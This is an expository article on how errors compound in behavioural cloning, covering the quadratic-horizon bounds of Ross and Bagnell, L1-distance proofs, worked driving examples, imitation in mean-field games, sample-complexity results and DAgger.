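# Compounding errors in behavioural cloning, for one agent and for populations of interacting agents

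## What behavioural cloning is and how its errors are measured

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The recordings pair each situation the expert met with what the expert did in it. A learning algorithm fits a rule to those pairs, and the rule then acts in the expert's place. Nobody has to write down what good performance consists of. This is very helpful for a task like driving, which Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* is easy for people to demonstrate but hard to program by hand. The method's known weakness is that small errors in the learned rule can build up over a long task. How fast they build up depends on the length of the task and on whether the surroundings react to the systems using the rule, as traffic does when many cars use the same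 one.

### A car copied from recorded driving

At each step of a drive along a winding road, a car is in some *state* s, given by its position in the lane, its heading and its speed. The driver chooses an *action* a, here a steering angle, and the car moves to a new state s′. Bumps and gusts of wind make this *transition* random, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *reward* r(s, a) scores each step, for example 1 while the car is on the road and 0 once it is off. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. It may change from one step to the next, so πₙ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s at step n. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in one run. A controller that steers ten times a second for one minute has a horizon of 600.

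The state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This condition makes the set-up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions.

We write π^E for the policy of the human driver (the expert) and π^A for the policy of the copy (the apprentice). To clone the driver, we record a number of drives, discard the order of events, and keep each state paired with the action the driver took there. Predicting the action from the state is then ordinary supervised learning, so any classification or regression method can be used.

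In supervised learning, a predictor that does well on its training examples can be expected to do well on new ones, provided that the new ones come independently from the same source. A photograph classifier roughly meets this condition, because mistaking a cat for a dog does not change the next photograph. In behavioural cloning, the learned policy influences the states on which it is later tested, so a car that steers slightly wrong changes what its camera sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) identifies this influence as the way imitation differs from the standard problem, and shows that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs between training and use, which in cloning is caused by the policy's own actions.

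Bagnell gives an example from a racing game, in which a predictor learned to steer from screenshots and promptly drove off the road. Suppose the only choices are left and right, and the predictor errs with some small probability. The first error moves the car away from the middle of the road, so the screen now looks unlike most of the training pictures. A second error is therefore more likely than the first was, and it takes the car closer to the edge, where the screen looks even less like the training pictures. Bagnell also considered more ordinary explanations, but the usual checks of supervised learning revealed no problem: a linear predictor was adequate for the task, the error on held-out data was close to the error on the training data, and a very large training set did not help.

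The difficulty is about as old as the method. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a person, so it was not strictly behavioural cloning. But Pomerleau already planned to train on human driving, and warned that the network would then need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the version that did learn from a person. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input, output a steering direction, and needed about five minutes of human driving as training data.

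A person who drives well stays in the centre of the road and so never demonstrates how to return to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van stood too far left or right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each view. The trained network drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed. This method works because simple geometry gives the right action for views the driver never had, which is possible in few tasks.

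Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. During training the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it continues text that it produced itself. The horizon is the number of tokens in the answer.

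### Cloning error and value loss

The theory of cloning relates how closely the copy reproduces the expert's actions to how much worse it does at the task than the expert. It is about how the first quantity limits the second.

The second is easier to state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over one run,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{H-1} r(s_n, a_n)\right],$$

where the states and actions are those that come up when π itself is driving. The *value loss* of the copy is J(π^E) − J(π^A). With the reward of 1 per step on the road, a copy that leaves the road for good halfway through a run of 600 steps loses 300 against an expert who never does. The learner does not see the reward at any point, because a recording of a drive carries no scores. If the expert is optimal the loss cannot be negative. If the expert is not, a copy may do better by luck.

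Names and scales for this quantity vary. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, call it the suboptimality of the learner, and Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, call it the imitation gap. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so their loss is the copy's expected cost minus the expert's, and one bad step can add at most 1 to it. Ramponi and colleagues let rewards run from −r_max to r_max, so the rewards of two steps can differ by up to 2r_max. The constant factors in these results are therefore not directly comparable.

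The *cloning error* needs one more notion. Write ρₙ^E(s) for the probability that the expert's car is in state s at step n, which is the expert's *occupancy* of that state. The error at step n, and the error for the whole run, are then

$$\varepsilon_n = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_n^E}\left[\sum_a \left|\pi_n^A(a \mid s) - \pi_n^E(a \mid s)\right|\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \max_n \varepsilon_n.$$

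The sum inside the brackets is the L1 distance between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when they agree and 2 when they have no action in common. The expectation weights each state by how often the expert is in it, which is where covariate shift enters the formulas. Suppose the copy matches the driver perfectly in the middle of the lane, but near the edge, where the driver always steers back, it steers the wrong way half the time. The L1 distance near the edge is then 1. If the driver spends a tenth of the time near the edge, the cloning error is 0.1. If a more careful driver spends only a thousandth of the time there, the same fault gives an error of 0.001. In a state that the expert never reaches, the copy's mistakes add nothing to ε, but they can add to the value loss, which depends on the states that the copy reaches.

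### Two conventions for the error

Ross and Bagnell's theorem uses a different measure, the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert. When the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, the L1 distance is twice this probability. If the expert always steers left and the copy steers left 99 times in 100 and right otherwise, the probability of a different action is 0.01. The L1 distance is 0.02, because it adds the 0.01 missing from "left" to the extra 0.01 on "right". Ramponi and colleagues find the same factor in a small game, where a copy that errs with probability α has an L1 error of 2α. A bound of C times the probability of a different action therefore equals a bound of C/2 times the L1 distance.

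When the expert acts at random, L1 distance and the rate of disagreement measure different things. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, and a copy has learned exactly this, the L1 distance between them is 0. But if the two choose independently, they will choose different sides half the time, so counting disagreements would give a perfect copy an error of 0.5. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore use the probability of a wrong guess for deterministic experts and total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, for random ones.

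Ross and colleagues average the error over all steps of the run, whereas Ramponi and colleagues use the error at the worst step. If the copy errs with probability 0.1 at one step of a 100-step run and never elsewhere, its average probability of error is 0.001 and its largest is 0.1.

Training programs usually minimise the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the expert's action, rather than either of these measures. Ramponi and colleagues use the L1 distance because it makes the analysis easier, and they note that Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, connects it to the log loss. Under this inequality, the L1 distance is at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the log loss that better imitation could remove. A low log loss therefore guarantees a low cloning error, but the bound is often much larger than the true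 error. For the copy that steers left 99 times in 100, D is about 0.01 and the inequality allows an L1 distance of 0.14, seven times the true value.

### When every car runs the copy

So far we have assumed that the road behaves the same way whoever is driving. Now suppose a manufacturer installs the copied policy in every car in a city. How fast each car travels depends on where the other cars are, and those cars use the same policy.

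The *population distribution* is the share of all cars in each state at a given step. It may affect only the reward, as in an example from Ramponi and colleagues where the reward includes a penalty proportional to the share of agents in the agent's own state. It can also affect the transition probabilities, as in a traffic jam, where the same pressure on the pedal no longer gets the car to the next junction.

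With a few hundred cars, this problem is hard to analyse because every car shifts the distribution a little and every other car responds. A *mean-field game* simplifies it by taking the limit of very many identical players, where each player responds to the population distribution but none can change it alone. Once the traffic at every step is given, a single driver faces an ordinary Markov decision process, like the lone car on the winding road. A policy that earns the highest expected total reward in that traffic is a *best response* to it. A policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if it is a best response to the traffic that arises when everybody follows it, so that no driver gains by switching alone. Ramponi and colleagues assume that the recorded experts are in such an equilibrium, as does most work on copied populations.

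In a simple example, each driver chooses once between two roads into town. The narrow road takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The wide road always takes 20 minutes. If half the drivers use each road, both take 20 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch, so choosing by a fair coin toss is a Nash equilibrium. If the experts choose this way, a clone that picks the narrow road 40% of the time and one that picks it 60% of the time both have an L1 cloning error of 0.2.

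One can ask how a single copy fares among experts. One can ask how everyone fares when all the cars are copies. And one can ask how much a single driver could then gain by deviating from what the copies do, a quantity that game theorists call *exploitability*. The answers, in minutes per trip, are these:

| | Copy takes the narrow road 40% of the time | Copy takes the narrow road 60% of the time |
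|---|---|---|
| Loss of one copy among experts | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of everyone when all are copies | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gain of one deviator among copies | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A single copy among experts loses no time, because the experts' traffic makes both roads equally fast. When everyone runs the 60% copy, the narrow road slows to 22 minutes and the average trip to 21.2, and a driver who always takes the wide road saves 1.2 minutes compared with that average. When everyone runs the 40% copy, fewer cars use the narrow road, so it takes only 18 minutes and the average trip falls to 19.2, which is faster than the experts' average. This is still not an equilibrium, because a driver who always takes the narrow road saves 1.2 minutes compared with the average. Ramponi and colleagues point out that an equilibrium need not be what is best for the population. A small or even negative value loss is therefore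 little evidence of whether self-interested drivers would keep to the copied policy.

Let V(π, ρ) be the expected total reward of one driver who uses policy π while the population follows the sequence of distributions ρ. Let π^E be the expert's policy and π^A the copy's, and let ρ^E and ρ^A be the sequences that arise when everyone uses π^E or π^A. The loss of one copy among experts is V(π^E, ρ^E) − V(π^A, ρ^E). The loss when all are copies is V(π^E, ρ^E) − V(π^A, ρ^A), in which both the driver and the traffic have changed. The gain from deviating is max_π V(π, ρ^A) − V(π^A, ρ^A), the difference between the best response to the copies' traffic and the copied policy in that same traffic. If the population affects neither rewards nor transitions, as with a lone car, and the expert is optimal, all three are equal.

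The literature does not always distinguish the error when one agent uses the learned policy from the error when everyone does. Ramponi and colleagues objected that earlier work on imitation in mean-field games had considered only one learner in a population that stays at equilibrium, which is of little use if the population will adopt the learned policy. In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) add random shocks that hit all players at once, and they consider separately how far the learned policy is from a best response to the experts and how far it is from an equilibrium when everyone uses it. For games with finitely many players, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define a value gap, the largest loss of any player when all use the learned policies, and a Nash gap, the most that any player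 could gain by deviating from them. They regard the value gap as the standard measure for one agent but as insufficient for several, because the learned policies will face players who can respond to them strategically.

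## Proof that one copy's loss can grow with the square of the horizon

A copy that picks the wrong action 1% of the time can lose more than 1% of the reward, because a single early mistake can spoil many later steps. Its loss can grow with the square of the horizon H. Bagnell notes that, based on ordinary supervised learning, we would hope for a loss that grows only in proportion to H. The proofs below are for one copy acting alone.

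### The theorem of Ross and Bagnell

Ross and Bagnell consider a task with a fixed horizon in which every step costs between 0 and 1. The expert is deterministic, and the copy starts where the expert starts. Let eₙ be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert at step n, in a state taken from the expert's own runs. Let ē be the average of eₙ over the H steps, and let C(π) be the expected total cost of a policy. The theorem is

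$$C(\pi^A) \le C(\pi^E) + H^2\,\bar e.$$

It holds for any transitions, any costs in that range and any method of training the copy.

The proof first bounds the chance that the copy has made a mistake by the end of step n. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) gives the algebra. Suppose the expert drives while the copy sits in the passenger seat and names the action it would take at each step. As long as the two agree, any given drive is as likely as it would be if the copy were driving alone. So the chance that a copy driving alone has made a mistake by the end of step n equals the chance that the passenger has disagreed at least once by then. That chance is at most e₀ + … + eₙ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

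Before its first mistake the copy pays what the expert pays. Afterwards it pays at most 1 per step. The extra cost at step n is therefore at most e₀ + … + eₙ, and adding up the steps gives

$$C(\pi^A) - C(\pi^E) \;\le\; \sum_{n=0}^{H-1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} e_i \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,e_i \;\le\; H\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} e_i \;=\; H^2\,\bar e.$$

The expression with (H − i) is the most informative. A mistake at step i can spoil every step from i to the end, so early mistakes can add the most loss. If the copy errs with the same probability e at every step, this expression equals eH(H+1)/2, which is only about half of H²ē.

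The full H²ē is needed when all the errors fall on the first step. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the original paper in which the copy's cost is (1 − ēH)·C(π^E) + H²ē. This can be read as a copy that has probability ēH of making a fatal mistake at the first step. If it makes the mistake, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and otherwise it incurs the same cost as the expert. For a given chance of the fatal mistake, the loss is proportional to H. The square appears because ē is an average over H steps, so it equals that chance divided by H. A steady error rate also makes the loss grow with the square of H, but in that case the square doesn't come from averaging.

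### A proof with L1 distances

Counting disagreements doesn't work for an expert who acts at random, so the next proof compares probability distributions instead. This proof holds for any expert, and it is the one that extends to populations. It uses the cloning error ε, the largest εₙ over all steps, and assumes that rewards lie between −r_max and r_max.

Let ρₙ^A(s) be the probability that the copy, driving alone, is in state s at step n. Two gaps matter, one between the states of copy and expert and one between their state-action pairs:

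$$\Delta_n = \sum_s \left|\rho_n^A(s) - \rho_n^E(s)\right|, \qquad G_n = \sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_n^A(s)\,\pi_n^A(a\mid s) - \rho_n^E(s)\,\pi_n^E(a\mid s)\right|.$$

Copy and expert start from the same distribution, so Δ₀ = 0.

**From states to actions.** Add and subtract ρₙ^E π_n^A inside the second gap:

$$\rho_n^A\pi_n^A - \rho_n^E\pi_n^E = (\rho_n^A - \rho_n^E)\,\pi_n^A + \rho_n^E\,(\pi_n^A - \pi_n^E).$$

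We take absolute values and sum over states and actions. The copy's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so the first term contributes at most Δₙ. The second contributes exactly εₙ, by the definition of the cloning error. So Gₙ ≤ Δₙ + εₙ.

**From actions to the next states.** The probability of being in state s′ at the next step is the sum of ρₙ(s) πₙ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) over all states and actions, with the same P for both drivers. Therefore

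$$\Delta_{n+1} = \sum_{s'}\left|\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\left[\rho_n^A(s)\pi_n^A(a\mid s) - \rho_n^E(s)\pi_n^E(a\mid s)\right]\right| \le G_n,$$

because the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) add up to 1 over s′. The road can shrink the gap but cannot widen it.

**Adding up.** Together these give Δₙ₊₁ ≤ Δₙ + ε. The state gap grows by at most ε per step, so Δₙ ≤ nε and Gₙ ≤ (n+1)ε. The value loss is the difference in expected rewards, which at step n is at most r_max times Gₙ:

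$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi^A) \;\le\; r_{\max}\sum_{n=0}^{H-1} G_n \;\le\; r_{\max}\,\varepsilon\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}(n+1) \;=\; r_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

The loss has one factor of H because the copy has up to H steps in which to drift away from where the expert would be, and a second because this drift adds to the loss at every step. The factor of one half arises because the drift starts at zero and grows steadily, so its average is about half its final size.

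Adding and subtracting ρₙ^E π_n^A weights the difference between the policies by the expert's state distribution, the same distribution under which ε measures it. If we added and subtracted ρₙ^A π_n^E instead, the proof would need the copy's error in the states the copy reaches, and recordings of the expert may contain nothing about those states.

If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the rewards of two steps can differ by at most 1 instead of 2r_max, so the factor r_max becomes ½. For a deterministic expert and a constant error probability e, the L1 error is 2e. The bound is then eH(H+1)/2, the same as in the passenger-seat argument.

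Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached a weaker bound for random experts at about the same time as Ross and Bagnell. Their copy is deterministic, and at every step the probability that its action differs from the expert's is at most e. With rewards between 0 and R_max, they bound the loss by 2√e·H²R_max. For a near-optimal expert, they bound it by 4eH³R_max plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum. This bound has e in place of √e, but H³ in place of H². They conclude that good experts are easier to imitate, in the sense that the same guarantee takes fewer demonstrations.

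The L1 proof makes both the square root and the cube unnecessary. In any state, the L1 distance between a deterministic copy and a random expert is twice the probability that the expert takes an action other than the copy's. So ε is at most 2e, and the loss is at most R_max·e·H(H+1)/2 for any expert, good or bad. The difference between Syed and Schapire's two bounds is therefore not a reason to prefer demonstrations from good experts, though there may be other reasons.

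### A task in which the loss reaches the square

Both proofs give only an upper limit, so the actual loss could be much smaller. In the following task, the loss nearly reaches that limit.

A car is either on the road or in a ditch. The expert always steers correctly and stays on the road. The copy steers wrong with probability α at each step. Steering wrong puts the car in the ditch at the next step, and it stays there. Each step in the ditch adds 1 to the loss, and each step on the road adds 0. Since the expert is always on the road, the copy's error probability on the expert's states is α at every step.

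The copy is still on the road at step n with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Its expected cost, which is also its loss, is therefore

$$\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right] = H - \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^H}{\alpha}.$$

For α = 0.01 and H = 50, the formula gives about 10.5, so a copy that is right 99% of the time spends about a fifth of the run in the ditch. When αH is small, the formula is close to αH²/2, which here gives 12.5. Because the cost depends only on the state, the L1 proof needs only the state gap here, and it then gives 12.25.

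The constant in the general bound is also nearly tight. Suppose correct driving earns +1 per step, while the wrong action and every step after it earn −1. For the same α and H, the loss is then 21.8, and the bound r_max·ε·H(H+1)/2 is 25.5.

The loss cannot keep growing with the square of H, because a copy cannot spend more than H steps in the ditch. With α = 0.01, the copy stays on the road for about 100 steps on average. In much longer runs, it spends nearly all its time in the ditch and the loss approaches H − 100. Quadratic growth therefore applies to runs short enough that the copy will probably make no mistake.

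### When the car can get back on the road

Now let the car in the ditch return to the road with probability β at each step, whatever the copy does there. The expected loss becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\left[H - \frac{1-(1-\alpha-\beta)^H}{\alpha+\beta}\right],$$

which is the earlier formula when β = 0. The table compares the two cases for α = 0.01.

| Horizon H | Loss if the car never returns | Approximation αH²/2 | Loss if it returns with probability ½ per step |
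|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 50 | 1.92 |
| 200 | 113.4 | 200 | 3.88 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 19.6 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5 if the car never returns, and by about 2 if it does. In the last column, each mistake puts the car in the ditch for about two steps, however long the run is, so the loss is close to 2αH. Bagnell therefore recommends reading the horizon in the theorem as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still have consequences, rather than as the number of decisions.

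Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let ē^A be the copy's average probability of error in the states that the copy itself reaches. Then

$$C(\pi^A) \le C(\pi^E) + u\,H\,\bar e^A.$$

The proof of the bound starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision. The copy then takes over the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all H. Each of these H steps adds at most u times the probability that the copy errs at the newly added decision. In the worst case u is as large as H, so for a fixed ē^A the bound grows with the square of H. But if the expert can get back to its usual states within a few steps, u stays constant as the horizon grows, and the bound is linear in H for a fixed ē^A.

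Cloning can be unsafe even where an expert could recover from mistakes, because it makes the error rate small in the expert's states, while ē^A is the error rate in the copy's own states. Suppose the expert could steer out of the ditch in a single step, so that u = 1. The expert never goes into the ditch, so no recording shows how to get out of it, and the copy may steer wrong there at every step. It then loses 10.5 in a run of 50 steps, the same as if the ditch had no exit. Its error rate is still 1% in the expert's states but about 22% in its own, and 1 × 50 × 0.22 is about 11, which is consistent with the theorem.

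So a cloned policy's loss avoids growing with the square of the horizon only if the environment puts the policy back on course or the policy has learned to recover. Pomerleau used shifted camera images to teach recovery. Another method, used in DAgger, is to let the policy act during training and have the expert label the states it reaches. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes the advantage of such interactive methods to the fact that the policy sees during training the states it will meet in use, and so can learn to recover from its mistakes.

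Some mistakes last until another mistake cancels them. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor learns to continue a sequence from the previous correct output, but in use has only its own previous output to go on. With error rate e, the expected number of wrong outputs in a sequence of length H is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{H+1}}{4e} + \frac12.$$

This formula describes a sequence with two possible outputs, where one error makes the outputs wrong until a second error makes them right again. For e = 0.01 and H = 50, it gives 9.4 wrong outputs on average, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent. The number of wrong outputs grows with the square of the sequence length at first, then linearly in long sequences, where about half the outputs are wrong.

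### The version with discounted rewards

Many reinforcement learning tasks have no fixed end. The value of a policy is then a discounted sum of rewards, in which the reward at step n has weight γⁿ for some γ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

The L1 proof carries over with one change. The loss at step n is still at most r_max·(n+1)ε, but now it has weight γⁿ, so the total is

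$$r_{\max}\,\varepsilon\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(n+1)\gamma^n = \frac{r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square of the effective horizon replaces H(H+1)/2. Xu, Li and Yu derived the same bound in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), using total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. They measure the error as a discounted average over the expert's states instead of at the worst step. In their proof, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from bounding the difference between state-action distributions by the difference between policies, and the other comes from bounding the difference in value by the difference between those distributions.

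Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, restate the result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence D and show that the loss is at most 2√2·r_max·√D/(1 − γ)². A sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, which they had used in 2019, halves the constant.

The paper supports the claim that the bound is tight with a small example. From the initial state, one action leads to a state that pays +1 for ever and the other to a state that pays −1 for ever. The expert chooses the good action with probability 0.9 and the copy with probability 0.85. For γ = 0.99 the copy's loss is 9.9. The L1 bound, with error measured as a discounted average, gives 10, which is almost exact, so the example supports the claim for that bound. It does not support it for the bound with √D, which gives about 295 and becomes looser as γ approaches 1, because it grows like (1 − γ)^(−3/2) while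 the loss grows only like 1/(1 − γ).

The example also resembles the fatal first step in Ross and Bagnell's theorem. The copy can err only once, at the start, and the discounted average makes that error look small. The ditch is a better test because the copy can err at any step. With discounting, the copy's loss in the ditch example is αγ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + αγ)]. When α is much smaller than 1 − γ, this is close to αγ/(1 − γ)², so the loss can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), in discounted tasks too. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the exact value is 9.0 and the approximation is 9.9.

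### The error rate that the theorem takes as given

All these results take the error rate e as known, and how small e must be for the bound to be useful depends on the horizon H. A controller that makes 600 decisions in a minute, each with a cost between 0 and 1, can lose at most 600. The bound eH(H+1)/2 exceeds 600 when e is above about 0.33%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a copy that is right 99.5% of the time. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the maximum, e must be below about 1 in 30,000. For a six-second drive, which has 60 decisions, about 1 in 3,000 is enough for the same 1% guarantee.

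These figures are for the worst task. The proofs assume nothing about the reward except its range, and nothing about the transitions except that they are the same for both drivers, so they must cover the ditch with no exit as well as a road on which every mistake corrects itself. Bagnell calls a number of mistakes of order H²e the best one can hope for. That is right for a guarantee that has to hold in every task, but in many tasks the number is much smaller. The columns of the table differ in what happens after a mistake, and held-out recordings of the expert usually contain little about that, although they do give an estimate of e.

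Whether a learner can reach such error rates is a separate question. Syed and Schapire split the error into the part that even the best available predictor would make and the part due to the limited number of demonstrations. More demonstrations reduce only the second part, at a rate that depends on the task, the class of predictors and possibly the horizon H. A bound in terms of the number of demonstrations can therefore depend on H differently from a bound in terms of ε.

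## Later proofs on when the horizon costs one copy less or more

Most later proofs bound the loss in terms of N, the number of recorded expert runs, because whoever trains a copy chooses N and the error rate follows from it. With a longer horizon, one mistake can spoil more steps, but each recorded run also contains more of the expert's decisions. Which effect is larger depends on the task, the candidate policies and the expert.

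### Counting demonstrations

Rajaraman and colleagues study a task with S states in which the right action in a state may differ from step to step. The copy is a table with one entry for each state and step. Each entry holds the expert's action if a recorded run passed through that state at that step, and a guess otherwise.

If the expert is deterministic, the copy can err only in states missing from its recordings at that step. Suppose the expert is in some state with probability p at a given step. The chance that N recorded runs all miss this state and the next run hits it is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 0.37/N. With S states, the error rate at each step is therefore at most 0.37·S/N. If the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, the passenger-seat argument then gives a loss over H steps of at most 0.37·(S/N)·H(H+1)/2, which is of order SH²/N. For 12 states, 50 steps and 1,000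 recorded runs, this upper bound is 5.6.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on SH²/N in general, except by a constant factor. The ditch example does not show this, because its expert visits only one state, and a single recorded run reveals the right action at every step. The same is true of the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight. A hard task needs rare states, so suppose the road has ten kinds of hazard, each of which appears at any given step with probability 1/N. Each hazard requires one of two steering actions. The correct action varies from step to step, and the wrong one puts the car in the ditch for good. With probability 0.37, the copy has no recording of a given hazard at a given step, and then it guesses wrong half the time. Its error rate is about 1.8/N per step, and with the same 50 steps and 1,000 runs it loses 2.2 on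 average, about 40% of the upper bound.

Querying the expert during training would not help the learner here, because the hazards come up no more often in N training runs than in N recorded runs. The lower bound therefore also applies to learners that can query the expert.

Knowing the transitions helps because a learner with an accurate simulator can see where each action leads, even in states the expert never visited. The method of Rajaraman and colleagues repeats the expert's action in states where one was recorded, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring the distribution of states close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, this reduces the loss to order SH^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that H^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on the horizon once there are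 three or more states. The loss falls because the learner can plan a way back after a mistake, so an early mistake no longer spoils every later step.

Unlike the bounds of Syed and Schapire, the 2021 paper also gives a reason to prefer good experts. In three-state tasks with a reward only at the end, a learner that knows the transitions and knows that the expert is optimal can reach a loss of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the horizon. If the learner doesn't know the transitions, an optimal expert makes no difference in the worst case.

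### Counting whole runs instead of steps

Counting reward over a whole run removes the horizon from the bound in some tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. R is 1 for a computer program that either passes or fails its tests, however long the program is, and H for a car that earns up to 1 at each of H steps. They also assume that the learner chooses among K candidate policies, one of which is the expert's.

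Let the expert again control the run while the copy only chooses the action it would take at each step, and let q be the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The two act identically until the first disagreement, so the loss is at most Rq. The older proof bounds q by adding up the error rates of all the steps, whereas Foster and colleagues bound q directly.

If all the candidates are deterministic, the proof is short. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a fraction q of runs fits all N recorded runs with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). There are K candidates, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the recordings has q ≤ log(K/δ)/N. The loss is then at most

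$$R\,\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon does not appear, because a run counts as one example regardless of its length.

If the candidates choose actions at random, the learner needs to use the log loss. Minimising it means choosing the candidate under which the recorded runs are most probable, since the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the copy's probability distribution over whole runs can be from the expert's, measured by squared Hellinger distance. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues deduce that the copy's loss is at most 8R·log(2K/δ)/N. They attribute the improvement to the log loss. But if the candidates are deterministic, a policy with no recorded mistakes minimises both the log loss and the number of mistakes, so the improvement comes entirely from counting runs.

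This result is compatible with the H² of Ross and Bagnell. In the ditch example, a copy with error rate α makes a mistake in a fraction of about αH of its runs. Detecting it therefore takes fewer runs when the recordings are longer, and N runs rule out error rates above roughly log(K/δ)/(NH). The loss for a given α is still about αH²/2, but the largest α not ruled out shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so the resulting loss is linear in H. If the mistakes are instead concentrated in a few runs, α need not shrink, but most of the mistakes then come after the first one in a run and add nothing to Rq.

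It is also compatible with the H² result of Rajaraman and colleagues, because K can depend on H. With two actions and S states, there are 2^S deterministic policies if the policy must be the same at every step and 2^(SH) if it can change between steps, which makes log K proportional to H. The table gives the bound R·log(K/δ)/N for 12 states, 50 steps, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05.

| | One reward per run (R = 1) | A reward at every step (R = 50) |
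|---|---|---|
| Same policy at every step | 0.011 | 0.57 |
| Separate policy for each step | 0.42 | 20.9 |

The bottom right entry is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues. Their direct count gives 5.6 there instead of 20.9, but both bounds grow with H². Sharing one policy across steps matters so much because, if a hazard requires the same action at every step, the recordings contain about 50 useful sightings of it instead of one.

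Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, so the top row is closer to practice, but log K may still depend on the horizon. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) includes a proof that training on longer stretches of a task exposes the learner to a richer set of histories. This increases the effective complexity of the policy class, and therefore the amount of data needed.

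With a reward at every step, a loss of order H/N is unavoidable even for K = 2. Suppose one run in N is foggy from start to finish, and the expert always steers the same way in fog, either left or right. The recordings contain no fog with probability 0.37. The copy then has a one-half chance of steering the wrong way, which loses 1 at every step of a foggy run, so its average loss is 0.18H/N. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order that holds even if the learner can query the expert and each wrong action loses only 1.

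Experts who act at random are harder to copy reliably. For them, the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order R√(log K/N), so with a reward at every step, keeping the loss below a fixed level can take a number of runs proportional to H². They show that this is unavoidable in general, although the bound is smaller when the expert's random choices have little effect on the reward. Rajaraman and colleagues obtained SH²·log N/N for such experts, which shrinks faster as N grows. They bound the loss averaged over many sets of recordings, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the loss that a single set is likely to produce. Suppose an expert tosses a coin between a lane worth 1 and a lane worth 0. After 100 recordings, a copy's estimate of the probability is typically off by 0.05, so the copy does better or worse than the expert by about that much. These differences cancel when averaged over many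 sets of recordings, but not within a single set.

### Asking the expert in states the copy reaches

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' method for teaching a policy to recover from its mistakes. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current copy drives, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these pairs to the earlier data and fits a new copy to all of it. After the last round, it keeps the copy that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions, to avoid labelling states that a poor first copy would reach but a better one never would.

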